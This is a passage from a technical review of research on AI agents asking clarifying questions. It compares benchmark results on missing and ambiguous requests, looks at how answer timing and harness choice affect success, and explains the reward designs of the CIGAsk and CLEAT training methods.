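5. Agents attempted each shortened request several times. The researchers called the gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if every attempt succeeded.
6. They discarded requests that had turned into different but valid tasks, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

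They selected 285 variants, 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. In some runs the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original request and answered only questions about the deleted details. The table gives the share of tasks a model solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Complete request | Details deleted | Details deleted, agent can ask | Share of the loss recovered |
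|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

These gains were observed directly, because the agents received answers and carried on working. The size of the loss depends partly on how the researchers selected the tasks and variants. They set the share of outcome-critical MCP-Atlas variants at half, and three of the five models score 100% on the complete requests because the researchers kept only tasks those models had solved.

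Selection also affects the largest gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions. Without asking, it had solved none of the 31 repairs labeled outcome-critical and all of the other 69, which suggests that the labels came from its own runs. The whole gain came from those 31 tasks, some of which it might have solved on another try without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 without asking, so the code probably contained enough clues to supply some of the missing information.

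### Agents that ask too much or too little

The models differed greatly in how often they asked. The table gives each model's asking rate and, for MCP-Atlas, how many percentage points its success rate rose when it could ask.

| Model | Asked, MCP-Atlas | Asked, TheAgentCompany | Asked, SWE-Bench Pro | Gain, MCP-Atlas | Gain per question, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 32 | 0.07 |
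| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 32 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | 31 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 21 | 0.15 |

(Pu and colleagues describe the asking rates as shares of runs, but another of their tables gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 73% on TheAgentCompany. The higher figures may count tasks on which the model asked in any of its three runs.)

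On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 gained no more than Sonnet 4.5 but asked more than twice as many questions. A language model that reviewed the questions flagged over-asking in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and under-asking in 31% of the runs in which Gemini 3 Flash did. Unneeded questions may also reduce success. On the 20 benign MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, although this is a difference of only two tasks.

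Pu and colleagues also tested whether a stated cost changes this behaviour by adding a sentence or two about the user to Sonnet 4.5's prompt and counting its questions on MCP-Atlas. The gain here is measured by the average checkpoint score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

| What the prompt conveyed about the user | Questions per 100 runs | Gain in checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, and to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 41 | 16.7 points |
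| Nothing | 62 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 80 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting in a live session and waiting for questions | 89 | 25.6 points |

Each of the 41 questions put to the busy user added about 40 points to the score of one run. When the prompt described a waiting user instead of giving no description, the model asked 27 more questions per 100 runs, but each added only about 9 points. So Sonnet 4.5 dropped many of its less useful questions when it had a reason to, unlike the small models that Pathak and Krishna tested. But these prompts also included instructions ("Do not guess" in one case), so they test whether the model obeys as much as whether it weighs a question's benefit against the user's time. The scores also don't subtract anything for that time.

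### How long an answer stays useful

A correct answer can come too late if the agent has already built the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this with 84 of the LHAW variants. They prevented the agent from asking questions and had the program supply the missing detail at a fixed point, with a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." They tested points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the complete request.

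They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself. If C(t) is the share of the work done by time t that depends on the missing detail, then

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

A missing goal should affect nearly everything the agent does from its first action, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data. The table again shows the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

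| Missing detail | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

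Delaying the answer hurt most on MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal. An answer 10% of the way through the task recovered almost all of the loss, while an answer at 30% recovered only a quarter of it. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action, and the agent has to ask about the goal almost immediately. Answers about missing inputs lost their value more slowly.

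The results mostly contradict the abstract's stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, even answers at 90% gave much better results than no answer, for every kind of detail in the table. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about the goal made no difference, and the clearest harm came from answers about inputs at 90%. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 task-model combinations, so a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

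Late answers still helped with repairs, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its work, which isn't true of a programmer with a backup. Some repairs also took a fully informed agent only one action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment. In TheAgentCompany, timing had no clear effect on goals, but agents solved only 20% of the goal tasks even with the complete request.

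Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions freely in 100 TheAgentCompany sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. For questions about goals, that criticism is fair if the MCP-Atlas pattern holds elsewhere, but the study found no best time for those questions on TheAgentCompany. Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), although it asked later and less often.

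### Missing details, ambiguous details and the software around the model

*AM-Bench* compares omission with ambiguity by giving each of its 48 tasks a complete version and six incomplete ones. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The request with an ambiguous goal is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the request with a missing goal only names the file.

The benchmark also varies the harness, the program that feeds information to a model and carries out its tool calls. Each of five models ran in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. The evaluators counted a run as a success only if the agent both finished the intended task and obeyed the intended restrictions.

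| Request | Finished | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
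| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three pairs. In *LHAW*, however, Gemini 3 Flash did worse with ambiguous information, solving 19.2% of the tasks when a detail was replaced with vague words such as "the file" and 29.6% when the detail was deleted. *LHAW* suggests that a vague phrase leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion is easier to notice. The vague wording in the three pairs was also more informative, since "a suitable summary" still tells an agent to summarise something, whereas a vague phrase in place of a filename adds almost nothing. The labels "missing" and "ambiguous" therefore don't predict which request is harder.

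The 0% result for missing constraints is largely due to the scoring. In one task, the agent has to schedule a customer meeting, and the complete request forbids it to open certain protected profiles. The incomplete version omits the ban and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful, but the agent still fails if it opens a protected profile. A careful employee might have checked first, but might also have failed.

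Agents searched more when the context was ambiguous, using 181,000 tokens per run compared with 107,000 for the complete request, but they succeeded far less often. Much of the extra effort probably went into comparing candidate data sources.

The last column of the table contains estimates. Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failing. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request:

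estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

C is 1 if the run asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is the run's actual result, and F is the average result with the complete request. This assumes that one reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start. The observed results in *LHAW* suggest this is optimistic. GPT-5.2 asked on almost every MCP-Atlas task, but with a user's help it reached only 76% on the outcome-critical ones, compared with 100% with the complete requests.

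The gain of 3.2 points for missing constraints implies that agents asked questions in only about 4% of those runs, compared with roughly 30% when the goal was missing. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but little prompts it to ask about a ban it hasn't been told about.

The choice of harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the choice of model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests in the NullClaw harness, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Codex had a higher observed success rate than NullClaw (22.2% against 19.9%), but NullClaw's estimated success rate was 6.4 points higher. The best harness also depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. A developer who tests how a model asks questions in one harness may therefore see quite different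 behaviour in another.

### Rewarding a question for what its answer reveals: CIGAsk

Prompts change how often a model asks questions, but training can also change which questions it asks. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng describe CIGAsk, which trains a language model to answer questions about documents. In one example, the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table of accounts has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", got no useful information from the reply, and gave the wrong figure, 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

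This is a question-answering task in which the model is given the document, so it doesn't need to explore. It can only think, ask or answer. That makes the problem simpler than Ask-to-Act, where a robot had to find the candidates before it could ask about them.

CIGAsk builds on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, five in this case, and each receives a reward r. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

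advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the words of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for straying too far from a fixed reference copy. It needs no separate critic to estimate future reward.

The reward has three parts:

reward = answer score + 0.3 · information gain + asking bonus

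The answer score measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, from 0 to 1. The information gain rewards each question for its reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

The comparison is counterfactual because the second term describes a conversation in which the user never replied. Suppose the reference copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the question earns 0.42. If the reply to "Could you provide more context?" leaves the probability at 0.2, the question earns nothing. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 so one reply can't dominate the reward.

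Li and colleagues keep the reference copy frozen. When they let the model in training score its own questions, the scoring standard shifted with every update, and the final answer score was 0.607, compared with 0.795 using the frozen copy.

Information gain gives no signal if the model never asks, so the third part rewards the decision itself:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
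| The request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This bonus favors asking. If p is the model's estimated probability that a request is ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking is better when p is above one third. If the bottom right cell were +0.3, the threshold would be one half.

Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same credit, so it would reward a useless question if a lucky answer followed. CIGAsk compares the information gains separately and adds the resulting credit only where the model asked a question. The answer score and the bonus still apply to the whole attempt.

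### What CIGAsk's false alarms cost

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o playing the user. The results are for PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. A false alarm means the model asked about a request that was already clear.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
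| Prompt to ask first, then answer (FATA) | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose at each turn (ReAct) | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain but no bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus but no information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

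FATA has a perfect asking rate but the worst answers in the table. ReAct asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones, so its asking had no useful relation to whether a request needed clarification. The rows for partial rewards show fairly clearly that the bonus taught the model when to ask and the information gain improved what it asked.

CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. Given 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. It would decide correctly whether to ask in 76% of cases, compared with 84% for an agent that never asked. CIGAsk still answers much better than models that never ask, because unnecessary questions do little harm to its answers on this dataset. Users may be less satisfied,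 however, because they would have to reply to all 358 questions.

How often a model asks unnecessary questions about clear requests seems to depend on the starting model. With the same method and settings, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the exact differences may change if training is repeated.

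The method also needs privileged information during training, namely the correct answer and a label for each request, as well as a simulated user that replies sensibly. When a weaker 3-billion-parameter model played the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases the researchers checked. The trained model then asked about 46.2% of ambiguous requests.

### Why an informative answer can be useless

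An agent can learn a great deal about a user from an answer that doesn't change what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them, but asking about an arrival deadline may settle the choice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding questions for the information they gain can still improve on untrained questions. In its simulated customer-service tasks, an agent uses software tools to look up and change orders or bookings, and a second model, the clarifier, can ask the user a question after each tool call. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 14.9% with an untrained one, which asked 4.2 questions per task.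 After training with an information-gain reward, the clarifier asked only 1.3 questions per task and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain of 2.4 points over having no clarifier is small on 165 tasks.

CLEAT instead trains on the difference that a question makes to the final result. For a conversation so far, h, and a possible subject for a question, z, it defines the value of asking as

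g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the agent's expected score if it first asks about z, and V is its expected score if it proceeds in its own way, which may include asking something later. A question has no value if the agent would do just as well without asking it or if the agent ignores the answer.

Training estimates this difference by playing the same conversation forward several times:

1. A fixed procedure lists up to six things the agent could ask about, such as a date or a budget.
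2. A small network, the controller, predicts the value of asking about each.
3. The program picks one subject with a preference for high predictions and another without regard to them, so that the controller's mistakes can come to light.
4. The agent plays out five continuations with the same hidden user goal. In two it proceeds, in two it asks about the favoured subject, and in one it asks about the other.
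5. The average score after asking, minus the average score after proceeding, becomes the controller's training target for that subject.
6. The agent learns from the same five continuations, and the cycle begins again with both parts updated.

In the flight example, suppose the agent proceeds without asking in two continuations, guesses differently in each, and scores 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. It scores 1 in both continuations where it asks about the deadline, so the measured value of that question is +0.5. In the single continuation where it asks about the airline, it still has to guess, so the measured value of that question is either −0.5 or +0.5, although the true value is zero. The controller can learn the true value only by averaging over many such conversations.

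The agent's update compares each asking continuation with the average of the two that proceeded, and each proceeding continuation with the other one. Because the program picks some subjects more often than the agent would, it weights each by

probability that the agent would choose it / probability that training included it

If the agent would choose a subject 10% of the time but training included it 50% of the time, that subject gets a weight of 0.2.

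The value of a question changes as the agent improves. An agent that learns to find the deadline in the user's calendar no longer gains from asking about it. Huang and colleagues therefore keep retraining the controller. Freezing it early lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points. After training, the controller asks about the subject with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent finishes alone.

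### Where CLEAT helps most

All the methods below started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the Travel test, the agent finds out a user's preferences, searches and makes a recommendation. In the Airline and Retail tests, from τ²-Bench, it acts using software tools. The other two tests give the agent no environment to explore: IN3 tests whether the model recognises that a request is vague, and AskMind tests question answering with information missing.

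| Method | Travel | Airline | Retail | IN3, correct decision to ask or not | AskMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Asks when unsure of the user's intent (INTENT-SIM) | 27.6% | 33.3% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 42.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| GRPO on final results | 42.3% | 24.3% | 27.5% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
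| Deng and colleagues' information-gain reward | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| InfoPO, another information-based reward | 35.4% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 68.2% | 46.3% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the paper's tests, including five not in the table. It beat the best competing method by 13.2 points on Travel, but by only 1.7 on Airline and 2.5 on Retail, where scores varied by one to three points between training runs. The evidence is therefore weaker for agents that act with tools than for those that mostly talk to the user.

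Huang and colleagues also replaced the controller's predictions with a measure of information gain when choosing which questions to try in training. This lowered success by 3.3 points on Airline and 2.0 on a similar telecom test, compared with unguided choices. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

Training CLEAT requires a simulated user, because only a simulator can repeat the same conversation five times with the same unstated wish. The method can subtract a penalty for each question, but sets it to zero where the benchmark doesn't specify one. In those tests, the controller will interrupt the user for any predicted gain, however small.

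### What a high asking rate leaves out

On IN3, CLEAT asks on 85.6% of the vague requests and judges correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The 85.6% alone is weak evidence of judgement, since an agent that always asks would score 100%. The second figure also counts the clear requests, where asking is a mistake. If v is the share of requests that are vague and f is the false-alarm rate, then

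0.8395 = 0.856v + (1 − f)(1 − v)

This gives a false-alarm rate of about 18% if half of the requests are vague, 23% if four fifths are, and 31% if nine tenths are. In that last case, an agent that always asked would be right 90% of the time, which is more accurate than CLEAT. Overall accuracy can therefore also mislead when one kind of request is much more common, as it did in PACIFIC, where never asking looked better than CIGAsk.

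Neither rate measures whether the agent asked the right question, because any question before the answer counts. CLEAT's conversations recovered 67.6% of the details missing from IN3's vague requests, with each detail weighted by importance. On AskMind, CLEAT obtained every missing point in 34.9% of tasks but answered 48.4% correctly, so it got some answers right by guessing.
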